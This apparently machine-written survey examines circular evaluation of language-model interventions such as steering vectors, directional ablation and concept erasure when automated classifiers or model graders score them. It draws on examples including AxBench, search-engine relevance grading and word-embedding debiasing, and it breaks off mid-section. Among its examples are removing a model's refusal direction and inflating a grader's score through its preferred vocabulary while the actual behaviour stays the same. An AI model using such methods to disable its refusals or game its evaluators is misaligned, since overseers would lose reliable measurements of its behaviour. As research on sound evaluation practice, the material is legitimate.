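# Circularity in judging model interventions with automated classifiers and model graders

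## How models are altered and how the change is scored

An intervention on a language model is a change to its internal activations or weights, made to alter its behaviour. Researchers have used interventions to make models more honest, less toxic or more willing to refuse a request. To check whether an intervention worked, they now often score the altered model's output with a trained classifier or a second language model given written instructions. The evaluation is circular if the score would rise even when the target property, such as honesty, did not, because the evaluation shares something with the way the researchers built or chose the intervention. Recognising circularity in an experiment requires some knowledge of how the model was altered and how its output was scored.

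### Hidden activations and steering vectors

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two terms to each vector, one from attention (which carries information over from other tokens) and one from a small feed-forward network (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Its value h at a given layer and token is a hidden activation, typically a few thousand numbers long. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

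Layers add to the residual stream, and a researcher can add to it too. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early method. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, one that expresses a property, such as love, and one that expresses its opposite, such as hate, then subtracts the second prompt's activation from the first's at a chosen layer. The difference is a steering vector, and adding it while the model continues another prompt should push the text towards love.

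A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each of their pairs repeated one multiple-choice question and changed only the answer letter at the end, so that whatever the two prompts had in common cancelled in the subtraction. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) writes the method in the form that is now usual. For N contrastive pairs, where xᵢ⁺ has the target property and xᵢ⁻ has the opposite,

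v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

and at generation time

h ← h + αv

The multiplier α is the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the property and a negative α pushes it away. Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They presented a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea at strength 2 and declined to recommend the diet at strength −2.

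Papers don't share a unit for α. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, rescale v to length one and set the strength in proportion to the size of each token's activation, whereas *What Does Activation Steering Control?* adds v at its raw length. A strength of 2 can therefore change activations much more in one paper than in another. Panickssery and colleagues found that too high a strength spoils the text, so researchers usually try several values and keep one.

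Many studies also drop the strict pairing. Arditi and colleagues averaged activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones from a different dataset, then subtracted the second average from the first. The algebra is the same, since a difference of means equals a mean of differences when the sets are the same size. But without matched pairs, fewer unrelated differences cancel, so any systematic difference in topic, length or style between the sets goes into v along with the property.

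### Removing a direction, turning up a feature, erasing a concept

Steering adds to the activation along a direction. Directional ablation, which Arditi and colleagues define for a direction r̂ of length one, sets the activation's component along that direction to zero:

h ← h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)

The term r̂ᵀh is a single number that measures how far h extends along r̂. Suppose activations had only two entries, with h = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0). Ablation would give (0, 4), and steering along r̂ with α = 2 would give (5, 4). A researcher can ablate the direction while the model runs or build the ablation permanently into the weights, and Arditi and colleagues show that the two are equivalent.

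Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The dictionary's entries, called features, often respond to a recognisable kind of text, and public collections give each one a short label. Researchers can turn a feature up by adding its direction to h, exactly as with a steering vector, or by clamping it, which means holding its value at a chosen level whatever the input. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) considers both methods.

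Concept erasure is more demanding than removing one chosen direction. After the edit, no linear classifier should be able to recover the concept from the activations better than a constant guess could. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls this condition linear guardedness. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for an edit that meets it by bringing the covariance between the activations and the concept label to zero. Among all edits of its class that do so, this one changes the activations least in expected squared distance. For a concept that is either present or absent, zero covariance means that the average activation is the same in both cases. LEACE is closely related to ablation. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering in its erasure mode is a special case of LEACE when the activations have mean zero and their entries are uncorrelated with variance one.

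### Kinds of grader

An altered model is easy to score on multiple-choice questions, because a researcher can read off the probability it gives to each answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues did this with 50 held-out questions for each behaviour. To test whether the effect carried over to ordinary writing, they also removed the answer options and let the model reply freely. An answer key cannot cover such replies, because a model can flatter a user, for example, in too many ways to list. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 10 how much of the behaviour each reply displayed.

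The simplest automatic grader for free text is a string match. Arditi and colleagues compiled a list of phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of them. This method takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but they point out that it does not measure whether a reply is coherent or harmful. To check for harm, they used a trained classifier, Llama Guard 2, a language model that its developers had fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Xenos and colleagues also use fine-tuned models as graders. They score answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark for truthfulness, with two fine-tuned Llama 2 models, one for whether an answer is true and one for whether it is informative.

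A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the activations rather than the text. It is often just a weighted sum of the entries of h. In that case, its weights form a vector of the same length as h, so they can also serve as a steering vector. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes steering with a probe's weights among the 23 methods it compares.

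The remaining kind is the model grader, a general-purpose language model that receives the text along with a rubric, the written scoring instructions. It needs no training examples, and a researcher can have it score a new property by rewriting the rubric. Researchers can also get a label without having the grader generate text. *Genesis Steering* (2026) derives the label from the probabilities that its grader, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, assigns to the letters of the answer options.

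*Genesis Steering* also compares its model grader with other graders on the same steered replies. On 45,200 replies to harmful requests, the model grader and a trained classifier from the HarmBench benchmark agreed in 94.9 percent of cases. Both labelled about nine in ten replies harmless, so they would agree about 81 percent of the time even if they assigned those labels at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.74. On 28,400 replies to benign requests, the model grader counted 46.3 percent as refusals, while a string match for explicit refusal phrases counted 34.4 percent. The measured size of a steering effect can thus depend a good deal on the grader used.

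Researchers rely on such instruments in large part because there are too many replies for people to read. A person who read one reply a minute would need more than 1,200 hours for the replies in that comparison. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) tests its steering method on about 32,000 examples from one benchmark and about 72,000 from another. Some researchers still prefer a rule where one is sufficient. *RealControlBench* (2026) uses a program to check whether a reply obeys a stated constraint, and a model grader to judge whether the reply is coherent and addresses the request. Model graders are also common outside steering research. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1 percent used a model grader before 2023, and 46 percent did in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell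 from 51 to 43 percent.

### One case from start to finish

AxBench is a benchmark for comparing steering methods. Wu and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. The benchmark starts from 500 short concept descriptions, taken from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features for Google's Gemma 2 models. One description might be "references to sailing" (an invented example).

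A language model first writes the training data, which consists of 144 instructions with responses for each concept. Half of the responses contain the concept (the positive examples) and half do not (the negative examples). All the concepts draw their negative examples from a shared set, so the negatives for a concept such as sailing are not rewrites of its positives. To build the simplest steering vector, Wu and colleagues subtract the mean activation over the negative examples from the mean over the positive ones. They multiply this vector by α and add it to the activations of a Gemma 2 model while it answers everyday instructions, such as a request to explain how to boil an egg.

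The language model that wrote the training examples then grades every answer three times, using a separate rubric each time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues, who reuse the scheme, describe the three scales as follows.

| Rating | What the rating depends on | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Answer and concept | No expression of the concept | Partial expression | Clear expression |
| Instruction | Answer and instruction | Unrelated to the instruction | Minimally or indirectly related | Clearly and directly related |
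| Fluency | Answer alone | Not fluent | Somewhat fluent, with noticeable errors | Fluent, with at most minor issues |

Under AxBench's concept rubric, the grader is supposed to judge only how far the text incorporates the concept and to ignore grammar and logical coherence. A string of nautical words without syntax can therefore earn a 2 for concept, so the fluency rating has to account for the missing syntax.

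The three ratings C, I and F combine in a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

with the score set to zero if any rating is zero. Suppose the model answers the egg question with a fluent account of life on a sailing boat that touches on eggs only in passing, and the grader gives it 2 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency. The score is 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.5. If the answer ignores the eggs altogether, the ratings become 2, 0 and 2, and the score is 0. An ordinary average would have given 1.67 and 1.33, so the harmonic mean turns a small step down into a total loss. With whole-number ratings an answer can in fact receive only five scores: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.

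Wu and colleagues tried several strengths for each method, chose one, and averaged these scores. On the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, asking for the concept in the prompt scored highest and fine-tuning came second, while sparse-autoencoder features were not competitive.

The total score depends on whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging over answers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues take the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings, then average the results. The totals that Jafari and colleagues report match the other order, in which each of the three ratings is averaged over all answers and the harmonic mean is taken of those averages. Suppose one answer is rated 2, 0, 2 and another 0, 2, 2. Under the first method both answers score zero, so the total is zero. Under the second, the averages are 1, 1 and 2, and the total is their harmonic mean, 1.2.

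### The scheme in 2026

The AxBench scheme remained common in steering research throughout 2026. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the benchmark to defend sparse autoencoders, which came close to one of the fine-tuning baselines when their features were better chosen. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports a classifier's results alongside the three ratings and their harmonic mean, which it treats as the stricter test. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applies the same formula with GPT-4.1-mini as grader. *MAxBench* (2026) keeps the three ratings but adds a measure of diversity, so a model steered towards animals scores better if it mentions many different ones. Xenos and colleagues also use the scheme, and had people rate some of the outputs on the same three scales. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations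 Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, mainly study how models arrange related ideas, but they use adapted AxBench rubrics to confirm that their steering vectors produce the intended concepts. For concepts such as a temperature, they also search the text for the term itself.

The grader in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) sorts each answer into one of three classes instead of rating it: normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses a coherence rating from 1 to 5. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), the grader gives separate ratings from 0 to 4 for the presence of the concept and the preservation of the task, and flags answers that have collapsed into repetition or broken formatting. It receives the steered answer, an unsteered answer, and an answer from a model steered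 in a random direction, all shuffled and unlabeled.

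## What makes an evaluation circular

In AxBench, the language model that writes the examples used to build a steering vector later grades the vector's effect. This kind of overlap makes an evaluation circular only if it lets the score rise without a change in the target property. A grader can also make mistakes unrelated to how the intervention was built, and those need different remedies.

An evaluation can be circular even if the intervention worked. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with search engines in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They scored the top 60 entries from a 2024 competition with human assessors and with Umbrela, a model grader that rates how relevant a document is to a query. The two methods ranked the systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.84 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). Dietz and colleagues then re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's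 own grades. The results improved according to the human assessors, so the gain was real. But Umbrela now scored twelve systems above 0.95 out of 1, while the human assessors scored the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. Tau fell to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the top 20 systems. Umbrela's scores no longer showed how large the gain was or which system was best.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned that a model used both to retrieve documents and to judge them might reach a perfect score, though it suggested that such a model might be too expensive to run as a search engine. Expense did not keep model graders out of the competition, since one of the original entries already contained one. That entry scored 0.81 when judged by Umbrela but 0.63 when judged by human assessors. *Judging the Judges* (2025) likewise describes a submitted run that did consistently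 better under automatic judgments than under manual ones.

### A simple model of the score

Suppose a grader's score for a text is

S = aT + bM + e

where T is the amount of the target property, M is the amount of a surface marker such as hedging phrases, and e is random error with an average of zero. The numbers a and b express how strongly the grader responds to each. If an intervention moves T by t and M by m on average, the expected change in the score is

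ΔS = at + bm

The score tracks the target only if bm is close to zero, which happens when the grader ignores the marker (b is near zero) or the intervention leaves the marker alone (m is near zero). In a circular evaluation, the shared element makes the intervention tend to add the markers that the grader rewards.

In the extreme case, the grader's score depends only on the marker, so S = M. Suppose T and M, measured in standard deviations, correlate at 0.9 in ordinary text. A researcher who checks the grader on ordinary text will find that its scores correlate at 0.9 with the target property and account for 81 percent of its variance, so the grader will look valid. If a steering vector then raises M by one standard deviation and leaves T unchanged, the score rises by one standard deviation. Anyone who relied on the pattern in ordinary text would wrongly infer that T had risen by 0.9 standard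 deviations. The correlation came from the way human writers combine the property with the marker, and a vector added to a model's activations need not preserve that combination.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy of such failures, in which the causal kind occurs when someone intervenes on a proxy that has no causal influence on the goal. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes an example from medicine. Patients with more ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat, die of heart disease more often, so researchers used arrhythmias as a proxy for cardiac death. A drug was approved because it reduced arrhythmias, but follow-up trials found that it significantly increased the risk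 of cardiac death. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, cancer researchers now ask two separate questions about any proxy: whether it correlates with survival in individual patients, and whether a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on survival. The correlation of 0.9 is evidence only on the first question.

A grader that does respond to the target can mislead in the same way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, in which a model has three possible outputs.

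| Output | Share of ordinary outputs | Acceptability (T) | Spurious part (M) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Across the ordinary mix of outputs, score and acceptability correlate at about 0.88. An intervention that moves the model from output 1 to output 3 has t = −0.5 and m = 0.8. The score therefore rises by 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.02, even though acceptability falls by more than half.

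Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a real case close to t = 0, although the intervention was a change to a prompt. The system identified defects, and a model grader checked its rationales. A revised prompt that used the grader's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate for rationales from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

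### Problems that resemble circularity

In the model, e stands for random grader error. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test in which a model grader changed its verdict on 16.2 percent of repeated items, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. This kind of error makes a comparison less precise without favouring the altered model, and it shrinks as researchers average over more answers.

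Ordinary grader bias means that b is not zero. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers with equal content and chose the more elaborate one every time. Such a bias distorts the measured effect of an intervention only if the intervention changes how elaborate the answers are, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the difference between two models.

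Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out what happens when a grader's accuracy differs between the two sides of a comparison. Suppose a grader recognises 90 percent of good answers and 95 percent of bad ones, both before and after a change to a system. A real improvement of 2.0 percentage points then shows up as 1.7, which is too small but has the right sign. Suppose instead that 65 percent of the changed system's answers are good, and the grader recognises only 87 percent of those good answers. The same improvement now shows up as a loss of 0.25 points, and grading more answers only makes the wrong figure more precise. This condition-dependent error amounts to circularity when it favours the intervention and comes from something the grader and the intervention share.

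Training-test leakage occurs when information from the test reaches the training data, or when the test data contain a clue that will be missing in real use. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, mention a medical dataset that pooled patients from several institutions. Positive and negative cases came from particular institutions whose patients had consecutive numbers, so the patient number predicted the diagnosis. Data from a new hospital would expose this leak, but new test questions don't expose a circular evaluation, because a vector that adds hedging will score well on any question if the grader rewards hedging.

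Over-optimisation happens when someone trains or selects a model too hard against an imperfect score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models against a proxy reward model trained to imitate a larger "gold" reward model. As the proxy's score climbed, the gold score rose and then fell. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds the same pattern with written rubrics. In its medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. Neither evaluation was circular, because each tracked a score that played no part in the optimisation. Reporting the proxy's score as the result would have made them circular. An evaluation can also be circular without any optimisation, because a steering vector that researchers compute by a single subtraction can already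 carry the marker that their grader rewards.

### What the two stages can share

Researchers can carry over an instrument, a description, a model or selection data from building an intervention to scoring it.

The most direct way to make an evaluation circular is to use the same instrument to produce the results and to score them. Dietz and colleagues did this deliberately when they sorted results with Umbrela and then scored them with Umbrela. In a steering study, the equivalent would be using a probe's weights as the steering vector and its output as the measure of success. Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a diagnostic test sometimes forms part of the reference standard for judging its own accuracy, often because the clinician who makes the final diagnosis has used the test result. The study then overestimates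 the test's accuracy.

An intervention and its evaluation can rely on the same description of a concept even if they use different tools. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses a human-written description of each concept to generate the contrastive pairs for the steering vector, and a model grader later uses the same description to score how strongly the answers express the concept. If a description of honesty mentions admitting uncertainty, for example, the honest answers in the pairs may contain many hedges, and the grader may give hedged answers higher scores, even though it never saw the pairs.

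When the same model writes the training examples and grades the results, it brings the same associations to both tasks, even if the instructions differ. If the model in AxBench tends to associate a concept with a few stock words, it may use those words in the training examples and look for them when it grades. Dietz and colleagues also warn that graders tend to prefer text from their own model family, which matters when the altered model and the grader belong to the same family.

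Selection data are the scores researchers use to choose a layer, a strength or a method. Cowley and colleagues grade each concept at several strengths and report the highest combined score. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* builds its vectors on 100 questions and evaluates them on 100 others, which guards against leakage. But its search procedure uses the grades on the evaluation questions as feedback, so the same grades guide the choice of settings and measure the outcome. The study also spot-checks several hundred grades by hand. Choosing by S favours settings where e happened to be high, which neuroscientists call double dipping. It also favours settings where bm is high. Grading fresh answers would remove the luck in e but leave bm unchanged.

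Fixing one kind of sharing may not fix another. If researchers replace their grader with a model from a different company but give it the old description, the description is still shared.

### Whether all model grading is circular

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that grading one language model with another is circular by construction, and that neither better models nor calibration can fix this. They mainly discuss agents, which are language models that call software tools and act on the results. They divide tools into three types. Observers, such as a sensor or a database query, report on the state of the world. Computations transform existing observations by fixed rules. Generators, such as a language model, produce new claims.

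The argument assumes three things about an agent's design:

- The system treats the agent's claims and its tools' outputs as interchangeable.
- It accepts any tool's output as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
- Claims from a language model can influence how firmly the system asserts other claims.

In such a system, one model can make a claim and pass it to an "expert" tool that is really a second language model. The system then records the second model's approval as evidence, although nothing has checked the claim against the world. A stronger second model would give a better-argued opinion but would still add no observations. Romanchuk and Bondar apply the same reasoning to model graders, because the grader and the model it grades both produce claims.

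Romanchuk and Bondar limit their theorem to systems that meet the three assumptions, and their reasoning holds for those systems. A steering experiment does not have to meet those assumptions. Researchers can treat a grade as a measurement with unknown error and use human labels to estimate that error. Romanchuk and Bondar's definitions allow for this, since a step adds justification if it introduces new observations, as human labels do. In Schultzberg's correction, researchers use labels on outputs from both the altered and the unaltered system to find the grader's error rates on each, then calculate the bias and remove it.

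The search-engine results are also evidence against the claim. The grader in both of Dietz and colleagues' comparisons was Umbrela, a language model. It ranked the original systems much as people did, but agreed with people far less once it had helped to produce the results it was grading. Since the grader was the same both times, its role in producing the results must account for the drop.

Romanchuk and Bondar are right about calibration that uses nothing except the grader's own verdicts. Xu and colleagues prove this for graders that compare two answers at a time. In their model, an answer's apparent quality is θ + cx, where θ is its real quality, x is the amount of a marker such as elaboration, and c is the grader's taste for that marker. Now pick any number δ, add δx to the real quality and subtract δ from c. The apparent quality becomes

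(θ + δx) + (c − δ)x = θ + cx

which is what it was before. Every verdict is exactly as probable as it was, so no quantity of verdicts can reveal how much of the apparent quality is real. On 48 sets of verdicts from real graders, every value of c fitted the data equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

Outside information resolves the circularity. Xu and colleagues use a small set of trusted labels to test whether a correction helps, or they compare scores for a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. In the second design, T is fixed and only M varies, so under S = aT + bM the two scores differ by b times the difference in M, which makes it possible to estimate b.

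Calibration can work, but it still requires trusted labels. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that when a grader is only as accurate as the model it grades, correcting its scores can at best halve the number of trusted labels that researchers need. Calibration is also far from routine. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that much of the validation of model graders establishes only face validity, meaning that the grades look plausible. Researchers who have not calibrated their grader on altered outputs cannot defend their study on the grounds that calibration is possible.

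### Whether a shared definition is harmless

The opposite view is that any sensible test requires the intervention and the evaluation to share a definition, so sharing one shouldn't count against the result. Researchers have to define honesty both to build an honesty vector and to measure honesty. If the two definitions differed, the evaluation would test something other than what the intervention was meant to change.

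This is correct when the score and the target are the same by definition. If the target is a reply of under 50 words, a word counter measures the target itself, so it doesn't matter how researchers built the vector. In the model, S = T and b = 0. Honesty and harmlessness can't be measured this directly. For these properties, the two stages share a particular wording, a set of examples or one model's reading of the wording, and any of these can introduce markers along with the property. The premise is about the meaning of honesty, but the stages in an actual experiment share imperfect stand-ins for that meaning.

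A shared definition can make a success uninformative even when the definition is correct. Hagmann and Riezler showed this for ordinary machine learning, where a model predicts a label from input features. They call a feature circular if the label's definition depends on it. For example, doctors grade liver failure from 0 to 4 by applying thresholds to a single blood measurement, bilirubin, and any value above 11.9 receives a 4. Hagmann and Riezler trained a neural network to predict this grade from 45 clinical measurements, including bilirubin, and it reached 98.1 percent accuracy by learning to reproduce the thresholds. Such a network cannot grade a patient whose bilirubin is missing or uncover new signs of liver failure.

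Their test for circular features has two steps. First, they fit a model to each combination of candidate features, adding up one curve per feature, and look for the simplest model that reproduces the labels almost perfectly. Then they fit a model with all the features and check whether the curves for the features left out of the simplest model are flat. For the liver grades, four measurements other than bilirubin explained 26 percent of the variation. Adding bilirubin raised this to 100 percent, and the other four then contributed nothing.

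A second experiment was about finding earlier patents that a new application should cite. The dataset defined an earlier patent's relevance by whether it belonged to the same family as the new one, or whether an examiner or the applicant had cited it. Hagmann and Riezler gave a neural network measures of text similarity along with varying amounts of this information, and scored the network by F1, which combines precision and recall.

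| Information given to the network | F1 on test data |
|---|---|
| Text similarity only | 75.9% |
| Also applicants' citations | 83% |
| Also applicants' and examiners' citations | nearly 100% |
| All the defining information | 100% |
| All the defining information in training, set to zero in the test | 0% |

The network with the perfect score was useless without the information that defined its labels, but the one with the lowest of the four ordinary scores had learned something about patents.

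In steering, the grade corresponds to the label, and whatever the grader shares with the intervention corresponds to the defining features. A high grade then confirms that the intervention produces what was built into it, which is useful to know but is little evidence about other behaviour. Unlike the labels in these datasets, a model grader's scores don't follow exact rules, so an intervention will seldom reproduce its grader's standard perfectly. The middle rows of the table are therefore the closer match. With applicants' citations alone, text similarity still contributed strongly to the network's predictions, but most of that contribution disappeared when examiners' citations were added. Circularity can likewise account for any share of a steering score, so researchers have to measure that share in each experiment.

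## Scoring with the classifier, probe or answer format that shaped the intervention

Researchers used the same instrument to build an intervention and score it years before they steered chat models, in work on word vectors, tweet classifiers and toxic text. The models in those studies are now obsolete, but some of the algebra applies unchanged to steering.

### History: removing gender from word vectors

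Older language systems looked up each word in a fixed table of vectors, called a word embedding. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, and differences between vectors often capture relations such as man to woman. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that these differences also reproduce the stereotype in their title. They tried to remove such stereotypes from a 300-dimensional embedding built from Google News articles.

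"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" (2016) took ten word pairs, such as she and he or daughter and son, subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and extracted the main direction the differences shared, a gender direction g of length one. The paper measured bias as the average absolute cosine between g and words that ought to be neutral, which was 0.08 for 327 occupations. To remove the bias, it applied directional ablation along g, which replaces each neutral word's vector w with w − g(gᵀw), and rescaled the result to length one. The projection of the ablated vector on g is gᵀw − (gᵀg)(gᵀw), which is zero because gᵀg = 1. Because the bias score uses the same g, it falls to zero for any choice of g, including a direction unrelated to gender.

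An invented example with two-entry vectors shows what the score can miss. The first entry is the gender direction.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| receptionist | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| captain | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −1) |

All three words now have a bias score of zero. But nurse still has the same vector as receptionist and points away from captain, so the second entry perfectly predicts each word's old gender association.

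In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found much the same in real embeddings. They tested the ablated embedding and GN-GloVe, an embedding trained to concentrate gender in a single entry that users could drop. In one test, an algorithm sorted the 1,000 most gender-biased words into two clusters without gender labels. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. They defined each word's gender by its projection in the original embedding.

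| Accuracy in recovering gender | Ablated embedding: before | After | GN-GloVe: ordinary version | Debiased version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Trained classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

"Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it.

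Not everything that remained was necessarily bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described an indirect bias between neutral words. For instance, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67 percent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. But they also wanted to preserve legitimate associations, such as those among fashion words or football words. The most biased words in Gonen and Goldberg's lists include "bra" and "training camp", so some of the clustering may reflect clothing and sport. The projection score can't help settle this, because it is zero whether or not the remaining clustering is bias.

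Human ratings can have a similar blind spot. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge which analogies were stereotyped, but an algorithm had generated those analogies along the she–he direction. The workers were therefore unlikely to see stereotypes stored elsewhere in the vectors.

### History: an adversary that trains alongside the network

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that a trained classifier can also give false reassurance. They wanted a network to predict something about a tweet, such as its sentiment, without encoding the author's race, gender or age. The usual method trains a second classifier, the adversary, to predict the attribute from the network's internal vector, while training the network to make the adversary fail. The two groups for each attribute were equally common in the data, so a guess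 would be right half the time.

After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary's accuracy for race was 49.0 percent, which suggested that the network no longer encoded it. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0 percent, and 59.7 percent on tweets the network had never seen. They repeated the comparison for other tasks, including predicting whether a tweet mentions another user.

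| Main task and hidden attribute | New classifier, network trained without an adversary | New classifier, network trained with an adversary | Share of above-chance accuracy that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 84% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 78% |

In all four cases the adversary itself scored about 50 percent, so its score would have suggested complete removal each time. But training only had to make that one classifier fail, which it could do by encoding the information in a way that classifier didn't detect. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained from scratch, could still detect it. Using five adversaries at once reduced the first figure to 54.8 percent, but none of the variants that Elazar and Goldberg tried removed the information completely.

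### History: detoxified text and the toxicity classifier

The third case is more favourable to automatic scoring. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic and measured the result with Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments. For one intervention, they also used Perspective to filter the training data, deleting every document that scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22 percent of the documents. For another, they filtered the model's output as it was produced, using a different classifier so that Perspective wouldn't both filter and evaluate. A third intervention, an early relative of steering, used a linear classifier on the model's hidden activations to push them towards less toxic text.

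The model generated 25 continuations for each prompt. For non-toxic prompts, the probability that Perspective flagged at least one continuation was 44 percent for the original model, 17 percent after the strictest data filter, 5 percent with the output filter alone, and 1 percent with all three interventions combined. The output filter did not use Perspective, but it reduced this probability more than the data filter did.

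Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. Average toxicity as rated by humans also fell, largely in line with Perspective's scores. But among the highest-scoring continuations, the raters found far fewer toxic texts than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger interventions. With the strongest interventions, the raters judged most of the texts that Perspective scored as likely toxic to be non-toxic. Of the flagged outputs from the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay".

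The share of flagged texts that are false alarms can rise even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose it flags 90 percent of toxic texts and 1 percent of harmless ones. If 5 percent of texts are toxic, about 17 percent of the flagged texts are false alarms. If an intervention cuts the share of toxic texts to 0.2 percent, false alarms rise to about 85 percent of flagged texts. The classifier then understates the improvement, because flagged texts fall by 78 percent while toxic texts fall by 96 percent.

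Once most flagged texts are false alarms, an intervention can lower the toxicity score further by suppressing harmless text about gay people. Welbl and colleagues found that data filtering had already made their model worse at predicting text about and by marginalised groups. After the strictest filter, the classifier flagged at least one continuation for 22 percent of prompts in African-American English and 14 percent of prompts in White-aligned English, although human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both.

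### Steering vectors built from lettered answers

An intervention and its evaluation can also share an answer format. Many steering vectors come from multiple-choice questions, and researchers often test them on more questions of the same kind. A higher score could mean that the model's judgement has changed, or only that the vector pushes it towards a letter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (August 2026) separates these explanations with Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation. The researchers build a vector, freeze it, and then change which letter stands for which answer.

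Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a particular situation. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. The prompt describes the situation and asks the model to choose A for taboo, B for normal or C for expected. To build a taboo-to-expected vector, the researchers subtract the mean activation over taboo cases from the mean over expected cases, both taken just before the answer. At that point the model is about to choose a letter, ideally C for expected cases and A for taboo ones, so the vector can contain a push from the letter A to the letter C along with any change in social judgement.

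The original lettering can't distinguish a vector that carries the judgement from one that carries the letters, because both would make C more likely relative to A. If A now stands for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, a vector that carries the judgement should raise A relative to B, which the paper calls semantic-label following. A vector that carries the old letters should raise C relative to A, even though C now means normal. The paper calls this extraction-index following, because the vector follows the alphabet position its target had at extraction.

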